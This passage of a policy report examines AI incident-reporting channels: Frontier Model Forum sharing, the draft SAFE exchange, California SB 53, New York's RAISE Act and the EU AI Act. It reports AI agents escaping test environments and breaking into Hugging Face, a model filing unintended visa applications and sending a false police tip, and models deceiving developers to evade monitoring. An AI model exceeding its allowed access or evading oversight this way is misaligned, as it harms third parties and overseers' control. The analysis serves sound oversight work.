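| C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The credits add up to six, the number of distinct failures. With this way of scoring, dividing the point for each failure equally among the members who reported it gives the same credits. This shortcut is useful in larger pools, because ten members can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders.

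But the rule rewards copying. If B reads A's reports and resubmits failures 1 and 2 as its own, A and B share the points for four failures. A's credit falls from 3 to 2 and B's rises from 2 to 3, although the pool contains no new information. A could recover part of the loss by registering a subsidiary as a fourth member and filing every report under both names.

Fabrication earns even more credit than copying. If C invents a failure that nobody else has reported, it gets a full point and doubles its credit. A member who independently confirms another's report gets only a share of an existing point, even though the confirmation may persuade everyone to act.

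The operator could credit only the first member to report a failure. Copying would then earn nothing, but members might rush to file half-finished reports. A better defence against copying is to collect reports in rounds and release none until the round closes. ORX does roughly this in its quarterly cycle, checking each quarter's submissions before any member can see them. The operator could then reward independent confirmation within the same round, because members would have had nothing to copy.

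### Making invented data unprofitable

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) presents a rule against fabrication for a simple kind of data. Each member can pay to take measurements from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), and all of them want to know its mean. If the operator simply pools the measurements, a member can save money by inventing some. It still gets everyone else's real data and can ignore the numbers it invented, but the other members can't ignore them because they don't know which ones are fake.

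The mechanism compares each member's data with the data the others submit, then adds errors to the data it returns to that member. The errors grow with the difference. In a simplified version, a member whose average is one unit from everyone else's might get back data with typical errors of one unit, while a member four units away would get typical errors of four units. If a member can't see the others' data in advance, the most reliable way to keep the difference small is to take real measurements and report them honestly.

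If the others are honest, no member gains by cheating, and no member does worse than it would alone. The drawback is that honest members also get somewhat corrupted data. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined cost of measurements and estimation errors is at most twice the lowest possible total. The ten members in the earlier example fit this setting if their losses come from errors in estimating the mean. Their lowest possible total is about $63,000, so the guaranteed maximum is about $126,000, compared with $200,000 if they all work alone.

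The guarantee applies when one member cheats and the others are honest. If several members agreed to report the same false numbers, an honest member's data could look like the outlier.

The rule also relies on everyone measuring the same thing. A hospital that treats sicker patients will honestly report more infections than its peers, and the mechanism would give it worse data as a result. The operator could avoid this only by predicting each member's figures from its circumstances, much as CDC does for infections, but it would then penalise honest members whenever the prediction was wrong.

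### Where the models fail for incident reports

When serious incidents are rare, chance alone can make honest members look suspicious. If members average one serious incident a year and incidents are independent, about 8% of members will have three or more in a given year. In a pool of 20 identical, honest members, one or two would stand out in a typical year.

The models also fit written reports poorly. They treat records as interchangeable, so that a thousand are worth more than a hundred, but one account of a new kind of failure can be worth more than a thousand routine ones. That account will probably look unlike anything else in the pool, and the mechanism against fabrication penalises records that differ from the rest. Operators also can't safely add random errors to text, since a warning that names the wrong valve or software version could cause an accident.

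Test results fit the models better than incident reports do. An organisation can run more tests if it has a reason to, the results are often numerical, and several members can run the same test on the same system. A rule that compares members' results could then detect invented ones, if the members had agreed on the test procedure.

An operator has to check some incident reports against other evidence, such as logs, radar tracks or medical records. Suppose a fabricated report earns a member a credit worth $5,000 and the operator audits one report in ten. If an audit always exposes a false report and cancels the credit, a member who fabricates reports will lose money on average if the penalty exceeds $45,000. A penalty that large might also deter members from reporting events they weren't sure about. The operator could reduce that risk by penalising only intentional falsification, the test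 the airlines' ASAP already uses.

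## AI developers' own channels: the Frontier Model Forum and the SAFE proposal

Six large AI developers exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body whose brief separated information sharing from incident reporting. This channel is running, but the Forum publishes no figures about it. In August 2026 a much wider alliance of technology companies proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for incidents in which AI agents break into systems or breach confidential information. SAFE still appears to be a draft, and the developers whose agents caused the best-known break-ins have not joined the alliance.

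### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta were also members by November 2025, when Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed the membership. In March 2025 every member firm signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

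- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

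Only member firms may take part, and the agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. The Forum also tried smaller exchanges, notifying researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

These categories fit attacks by outsiders better than accidents. After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, a member could perhaps have reported an offensive cyber capability. But much of the fault lay in a contractor's set-up, which is neither a flaw in the model nor an attack on it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all Forum members but disclosed their breaches separately. It isn't clear whether they had warned one another privately.

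The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. It has not explained how these systems work, and Felstead found very few public details about how members share information. So outsiders can't tell whether the Forum removes the sender's name, who at each company may read a report, or whether a recipient may use it to improve a product. Airlines in ASIAS have published answers to most of these questions without exposing any flight data.

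### A year of sharing without counts

In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* covers two of the four kinds of metric, and only in words:

| Kind of metric | What the Forum reported |
|---|---|
| Contribution | Members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols |
| Quality | Nothing |
| Use | The information supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and helped the Forum to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve good or harmful purposes |
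| Outcome | Nothing |

The new guidance and datasets are the best evidence of use, because the Forum could not easily have made them without its members' help. The rest is hard to assess. All six members might be sharing every week, or one might have supplied nearly everything.

The Forum could publish figures on sharing among its members without revealing what they share, so confidentiality does not explain the lack of numbers. The Tech Coalition publishes how many companies upload signals to Lantern and how many act on them, while keeping the signals secret. Because the Forum has only six members, a breakdown by type of flaw might identify the sender, but a yearly total of warnings that led another member to change something would reveal very little. That total would also be more useful than a count of items shared, since one collection of jailbreaks might hold five prompts or five thousand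 variations on the same trick.

The Forum also announced that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI. It gave no date, so no one can yet check whether the pilot is on schedule. In late June 2026, the updates listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page did not include an announcement that the pilot had begun.

In November 2026, the Forum published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's capability, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and the capability score limits how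 far the others can change it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

The Forum could use the system as a quality metric by having members report how many serious jailbreaks they shared. A member would gain little by padding its total with trivial ones. But scores from different years will not be comparable, because the system measures how much capability a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 if a free tool can do the same thing by then. The number of serious jailbreaks would then fall even though no model had become safer. The CDC avoids a similar problem with hospital infections by comparing each year with fixed 2022 rates, and the Forum could rate a sample of new jailbreaks against the tools available in 2026.

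### What SAFE would require

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published the SAFE proposal for public comment. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE.

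Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the events that members would have to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.
- It has one of certain near misses.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report an agent's break-in at a real company even if it happened because the agent, or the people running the test, thought the company was simulated.

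The third event on the list gives operators a reason not to monitor their agents closely. An operator with good monitoring will suspect unauthorised probing early and have to report it if the agent continues, while one that rarely checks its logs may suspect nothing and have nothing to report. The draft could avoid this by basing the reporting requirement on what the agent did, with the time the operator took to notice recorded separately.

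Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report the deadlines below. The last column shows the date of each deadline if every period started when the operator discovered the incident, on Thursday 1 October 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Sunday 4 October |
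| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | Wednesday 7 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | Saturday 31 October |
| Report progress on repairs | 90 days | Wednesday 30 December |

If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company can report an incident on time many months after it happened. Discovery can be delayed, as when Anthropic's follow-up search in 2026 found an incident from January that its first scan had missed. Recording the dates of both the incident and its discovery would show whether members were slow to notice incidents or slow to report them.

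In May 2026, before the alliance existed, the Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Four business days will often be too short to find out why an agent misbehaved. That is acceptable if the first report covers only what happened and whom it affected, and the member can correct it later. If SAFE judged members on the accuracy of their first reports, they would have good reason to write as little as possible.

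A company can postpone the 30-day report for security, legal or investigative reasons, so the commitment is weaker than it looks. SAFE could count how often members use each exception.

### Flight recorders for agents

Members would have to keep detailed records of the prompts, the agent's steps, its use of software tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it had. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can act as a flight recorder because it has access to everything the agent does. He said SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system.

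That comparison is loose because ASRS takes written accounts, not recorder data. A SAFE report would combine the two, so it would contain more evidence than a typical ASRS report but be harder to anonymise, because a prompt or credential can identify both the company and its customer.

SAFE would analyse the reports for controls that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules and sample configurations. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agents need something other than the usual system for software flaws. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to patch, and the agent may behave differently the next time. In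 such cases, a test that other companies can run is more useful than a numbered entry in a list of flaws.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. An agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails does no damage that outsiders would notice, so only its operator can report the attempt. This also makes near misses the easiest incidents to suppress, which is a good reason to require members to keep agent records that an auditor could search.

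### Governance and the absent developers

The drafters want independent governance, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Public accounts of the draft describe no fine, expulsion or other penalty for a late or missing report. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement. A member would therefore risk little by missing a deadline, unless SAFE published how often each member reported on time.

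On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that GitLab, a software company, had joined the alliance. It described the security work GitLab would share but did not mention SAFE. There is no sign that the exchange has begun to take reports.

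Tech.eu reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still outside the alliance in October. If SAFE had been operating with its present members when these four companies' models broke into real systems, none of the four would have had to report to it. Hugging Face, as a victim, could have reported the intrusion, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, so they could take part in both channels. But they probably couldn't pass the Forum's material to SAFE, because the Forum restricts sharing to its members.

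The absent companies may doubt that the alliance is neutral. Its website calls open models "foundational to secure AI", which is awkward for companies whose best models are closed. Red Hat, one of the drafters, has argued that proprietary models caused the Hugging Face breach and open ones helped to resolve it. However, Google and OpenAI both signed the open letter supporting open-source AI that led to the alliance, so this cannot be the whole explanation. When a journalist asked why OpenAI was not a member, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, without saying that OpenAI was one of them.

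Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the absent companies, may create a rival. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they want to model it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. FINRA can fine and expel its members, so a body that copied it fully could be much stricter than SAFE. But if it also collected incident reports, the industry would have three partly overlapping sets of them, and a failure that appeared once in each might still look like an isolated event.

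### Why companies avoid writing down harm

Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, began work on it in 2018 and has spent eight years trying to persuade organisations to share information about AI incidents. He hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and connect them. This has not happened as he hoped, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the law for much of the failure.

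He points out that a person who sues over a defective product has to show harm. An incident report describes harm and often explains its cause. If the company is sued, it may have to hand the report over during discovery, when each side gives the other relevant documents. The engineers' most honest and detailed account could then become the best evidence against their employer, so companies have a reason not to write it.

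McGregor thinks the risk is growing because courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

This can prevent useful sharing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of adding $5 million to the cost of a lawsuit, an expected cost of $100,000. Suppose also that it would prevent a failure that ten other companies each have a 5% chance of suffering, at a cost of $1 million each. Sharing the report would be worth $500,000 to them in total and nothing to the company that wrote it. If a safe harbour reduced the chance of the report being used in court to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $10,000, and the company might share the report in the hope that others would do the same.

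But some of the $5 million would go to people the company had harmed, and a safe harbour might leave them without the evidence they need.

McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a form that does not add to the companies' liability. He also notes that many companies already keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing an event as harm. He is working on the design with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit.

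This would help a company to learn from its own failures, but it would add little to a shared pool of data. Another company reading a requirement to "block network access during tests" would not learn how the block failed last time. The method also depends on limited legal protections. American law generally protects what a company tells its lawyers in confidence, but not the facts themselves, and a company that shares a protected document with competitors may lose the protection. A company could also misuse the arrangement to hide what it knew about a dangerous product.

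McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, clearly labelled as such, and add other kinds of incident later. Governments already coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept that this protects them too. He welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define the competing terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

SAFE and the Forum's agreement also concentrate on security, which makes them easier to establish but leaves a large gap in coverage. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself without anyone having attacked it or gained unauthorised access, neither channel clearly covers the case. The AI Incident Database does cover such cases, but mostly after journalists or lawyers have made them public.

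SAFE does not reduce the legal risk McGregor describes. It has no formal safe harbour, and according to a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, the draft provides that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that a plaintiff could demand the records that members preserve for SAFE. The warning is fair, but companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence anyway. The added risk comes from records they would otherwise have deleted and any new analysis they write.

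The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. But the American cyber threat feed is a discouraging precedent, since few of its participants contributed even though a federal law protected them. SAFE would ask companies to disclose facts that are more embarrassing, with less protection.

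Parts of a SAFE report might qualify for that law's protection while the law remains in force. The protection would be less certain for a company that admitted its own agent had broken into somebody's system.

Aviation has a narrower protection that could suit SAFE. The ban on using ASRS reports in enforcement does not cover other evidence of the same event. A similar rule could encourage candid explanations by preventing plaintiffs from using a company's report to SAFE, while leaving them free to demand the agent's original records. Congress or state legislatures would probably have to create the rule, because an alliance cannot bind a court.

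### Antitrust law

Competitors that exchange information risk being accused of collusion. Felstead examines the concerns that AI developers who cooperate might restrict output, fix prices, divide up the market or share commercially sensitive information. He argues that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case can stop companies from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what they would allow.

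The antitrust risk depends on what developers share. A warning about a jailbreak reveals little about prices or plans, but a report on a dangerous new capability may reveal to rivals what a company will release next. An agreement between developers to pause work when a model passes a danger threshold is riskier still, because it limits what they produce, even if the public benefits.

Reporting rates can expose commercial information because they need a denominator, such as agent hours, that shows competitors how much business each member has. The pool operator can avoid this by collecting the hours in confidence and releasing only a combined rate. If six members report 30 incidents in 15 million agent hours, they learn that the group's rate is 2 per million. A member can subtract its own figures but still cannot tell how the rest divides among the other five, although in a pool of two it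 would learn its rival's figures exactly.

Felstead proposes new legislation, modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and clearer guidance from regulators. The antitrust exemption for companies that share cyber threat data is one precedent. Another is a law Congress passed in 1984, which limits the damages joint research ventures face if they notify the authorities. Guidance would be quicker, but regulators can withdraw it. In 2024, the American agencies withdrew general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place for more than 20 years.

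An exemption for anything that companies call "safety" would be too broad, because they could use it to delay a product that customers want. Lawmakers could instead list the data the exemption covers, such as incident reports and test results, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. That limit would be easier to enforce if an independent operator ran the data pool than if developers exchanged data directly. Felstead expects direct cooperation to allow a deeper exchange of expertise. Two developers may need that to test each other's models, but they don't need it to warn each other about a known failure.

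### Small developers, researchers and open models

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | No access unless they are members; the planned pilot would start with other advanced developers | Could join and would have the same duties as large members | Can submit and read |
| Independent researchers | No access to members' reports | Could take part and help to shape the rules | Can submit, read and download the data |
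| Makers of open models | Same restriction to members | Same rules as makers of closed models | Can submit and read |
| Confidential reporting | Yes, among members | Yes, followed by a public report when appropriate | No, it is a public collection |

The Forum's restriction makes some sense for information that could help someone build a weapon. It is harder to defend for ordinary jailbreaks, which may work on a small company's model as well as on a large one's. The Forum has said it wants to give others access to tools that are too sensitive to release publicly, but it has not said who would qualify.

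SAFE is more welcoming but could take too much of a small company's time. If the first confidential report takes 60 hours, a company with ten employees would use almost a fifth of its roughly 320 working hours over four business days to write it, while the same people were trying to stop the agent. A company with 1,000 employees would use about 0.2%. A short first form would reduce the burden without delaying the warning.

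The Linux Foundation's vetting may exclude some applicants. Weatherford said the alliance might not want some companies and organisations as members, and seemed to include some countries. Members may still run open models from developers the alliance has turned away, and those developers would then be poorly placed to learn of a fault.

SAFE would apply the same rules to open and closed models, but makers of closed models can usually detect more incidents. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can search its logs for them, whereas the maker of an open model normally can't see what people do with it once they have downloaded it. Suppose a closed model and an open model each cause ten break-ins in a year. The closed model's maker might find eight in its logs, while the open model's maker might hear about only one. If SAFE counted only developers' reports, the open model would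 look eight times safer.

The draft partly addresses this by also inviting the organisations that deploy models to report, since their harnesses hold the records. SAFE would have to identify the model in each report and combine reports from everyone who uses it. It would also need a different test of repair for open models, because their makers can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the maker of a closed model can replace it for all its customers within 90 days.

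## AI incident reporting to governments: thresholds, deadlines and penalties

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

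### Who must report, and how soon

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 15-day report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before understanding the cause.

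New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying its formal conclusion. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

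The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with half of California's minimum would fall under the European rules alone. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

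Suppose a developer discovers a serious breach covered by all three sets of rules on Monday 4 January 2027. The developer must report it to New York by Thursday 7 January, to the EU by Saturday 9 January and to California by Tuesday 19 January. SAFE's draft deadline of four business days would fall on Friday 8 January.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of "frontier" models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
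| What counts | Mostly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe | "Critical safety incidents", with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
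| Size threshold | Penalties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Penalties apply only to large developers | No revenue threshold |
| What other developers learn | Nothing directly; the state writes an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Nothing directly; the state writes a similar summary from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons |

The two state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk notes of New York's Act, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives New York's revenue threshold for large developers as $500 million, the same as California's. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a very large model must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. New York also makes large developers share the cost of running its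 disclosure scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

The American fines are small for the largest companies. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for one violation in California. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%.

All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. This was quick by California's standard, which would count only the days after detection, but the police complained of a delay of about two months.

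### The July breach against each threshold

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage;
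- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death, an injury or losses anywhere near $1 billion from the break-in at Hugging Face, which leaves the fourth kind of incident. This is the only kind that requires no actual harm, so it is the closest the law comes to covering near misses. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would have applied. Even if it did not, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and there was a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer decides whether to file, so OpenAI would have made that judgement first.

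*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports the California officials' view and OpenAI's notification to EU authorities. The European definition has a lower bar for harm, and the code of practice names cybersecurity breaches. However, the notification does not prove that the incident met the EU's threshold, because a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

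New York's law was not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 aligned some of the law's key definitions with California's, so a similar breach in 2027 might also fall below New York's threshold. If it did, New York's shorter reporting deadline would not apply.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, soon called the narrow law a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stronger bill two years earlier, told state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes by 16 November. He wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and outside evaluators to work at AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

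OpenAI had also asked for an amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. However, the quoted proposal requires monitoring, and a company could monitor its models without reporting what it finds to anyone.

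### Federal disclosure without a statute

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself had reported the matter to the government.

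As Hoefer recounts, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers they must report their models' incidents immediately and quickly repair any damage. Within days, the force held its first formal meeting and chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a channel for these reports. A day later, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents.

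The task force's "must" is hard to interpret because the demand came from the White House, but the practices published alongside it are voluntary. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the demand.

The guidance is more useful for its definitions. According to Hoefer, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. An event does not count if its primary cause is an outsider's instructions to the agent. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Developers can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

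Applying the definitions to three events from 2026 and one invented one shows how far apart they are:

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Within OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to officials | Yes | Yes |
| 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| False tip to the police | No, if nobody was hurt | No | Probably |
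| An outsider tricks a product's agent into stealing files | No, unless it causes injury or catastrophe | No | No |

The federal definition covers the most cases because it depends on what the agent did. It also avoids the main problem with SB 53, under which a developer can have a dozen serious failures of control and report none of them because nobody was injured. None of the three covers the case in the last row, although ordinary cybersecurity rules might.

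Under the guidance, developers should also learn from an incident by keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening their controls before restarting the system. A developer that did all of this would produce far better records than the "short and plain statement" SB 53 requires.

### What six companies promised by January

The administration had already persuaded SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to sign a voluntary accord on AI safety in September. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for some of its commitments, which CNA lists. Outsiders can check only some of them:

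| Milestone | Date | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models and stop them from entering systems unexpectedly | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the announcement is public |
| Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company or the auditor confirms it |
| Form an internal team for the same purpose | 31 December 2026 | Only from the company's own account |
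| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Rarely; a listed company may disclose the committee but not what it discussed |
| Put minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |

The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so one that misses the date can say it tried. The promise to hire an auditor is firmer, but the auditor could be ten people with access to every log or one consultant who reads a summary. The accord would be easier to monitor if each company named its auditor and published the terms of the engagement.

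None of the dated milestones commits a company to report incidents or to share an auditor's findings with the other signatories. All six companies could meet every date while the same fault went unnoticed at two of them. The milestones mostly measure whether an arrangement exists. The same weakness let auditors close CISA's outreach recommendations while its threat feed struggled to attract contributors.

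### Getting the lessons to other developers

The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can send a report made under SB 53 to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not provide for sending the report, or a warning based on it, to another AI developer. The state will give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. If officials review an incident in February 2027, just after the first summary, the next summary is not due until January 2028.

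Combining the data will also remove much of its value, because the law covers so few incidents. If officials review three in a year, a summary that hides the companies' identities may have to leave out most of what happened, because the details would let readers guess whose incidents they were.

GovAI wants governments to go much further. Its September brief recommends that they:

1. require reports of near misses;
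2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses;
4. make it easier to tell which developer's agent was responsible;
5. specify what data developers must keep;
6. test safe harbours for candid, early reports;
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and spread the lessons across the industry.

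The Hugging Face case strongly supports the fourth recommendation. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a law that relies on developers to report could not have alerted the government any sooner. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could report first, but only if it knew that an AI agent was involved.

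Independent investigation matters because developers choose the scope of their own inquiries. GovAI says that the limited, voluntary investigations after recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. An investigator with access to several companies could also have connected the breaches in Irregular's tests much sooner. A fair objection is that no government could investigate every near miss if developers had to report them all. GovAI proposes investigating only those that are serious enough, which would require someone to set the threshold.

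*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53 (lead writer Scott Singer), takes a more gradual approach. It argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. It therefore proposes that the state trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and decide early how officials will sort it.

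The Carnegie approach is reasonable for safety practices, which a company can describe in advance and an evaluator can test. It is harder to apply to incidents, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no explicit power to inspect the logs behind them. Officials cannot verify a report from its text alone. The approach therefore needs something like GovAI's third and fifth recommendations, so that companies keep records of incidents and investigators have the right to inspect them.

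### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the agencies' recommendations to Newsom were due. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are older, general laws, so a state can sue over an incident that its AI law did not require the company to report.

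OpenAI itself announced the break-in at Hugging Face. The state's other claims are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The complaint alleges that:

- OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped from their test environment;
- it misled customers and the public about how closely it controlled and monitored its experiments;
- it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing;
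- it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted descriptions of selected events.

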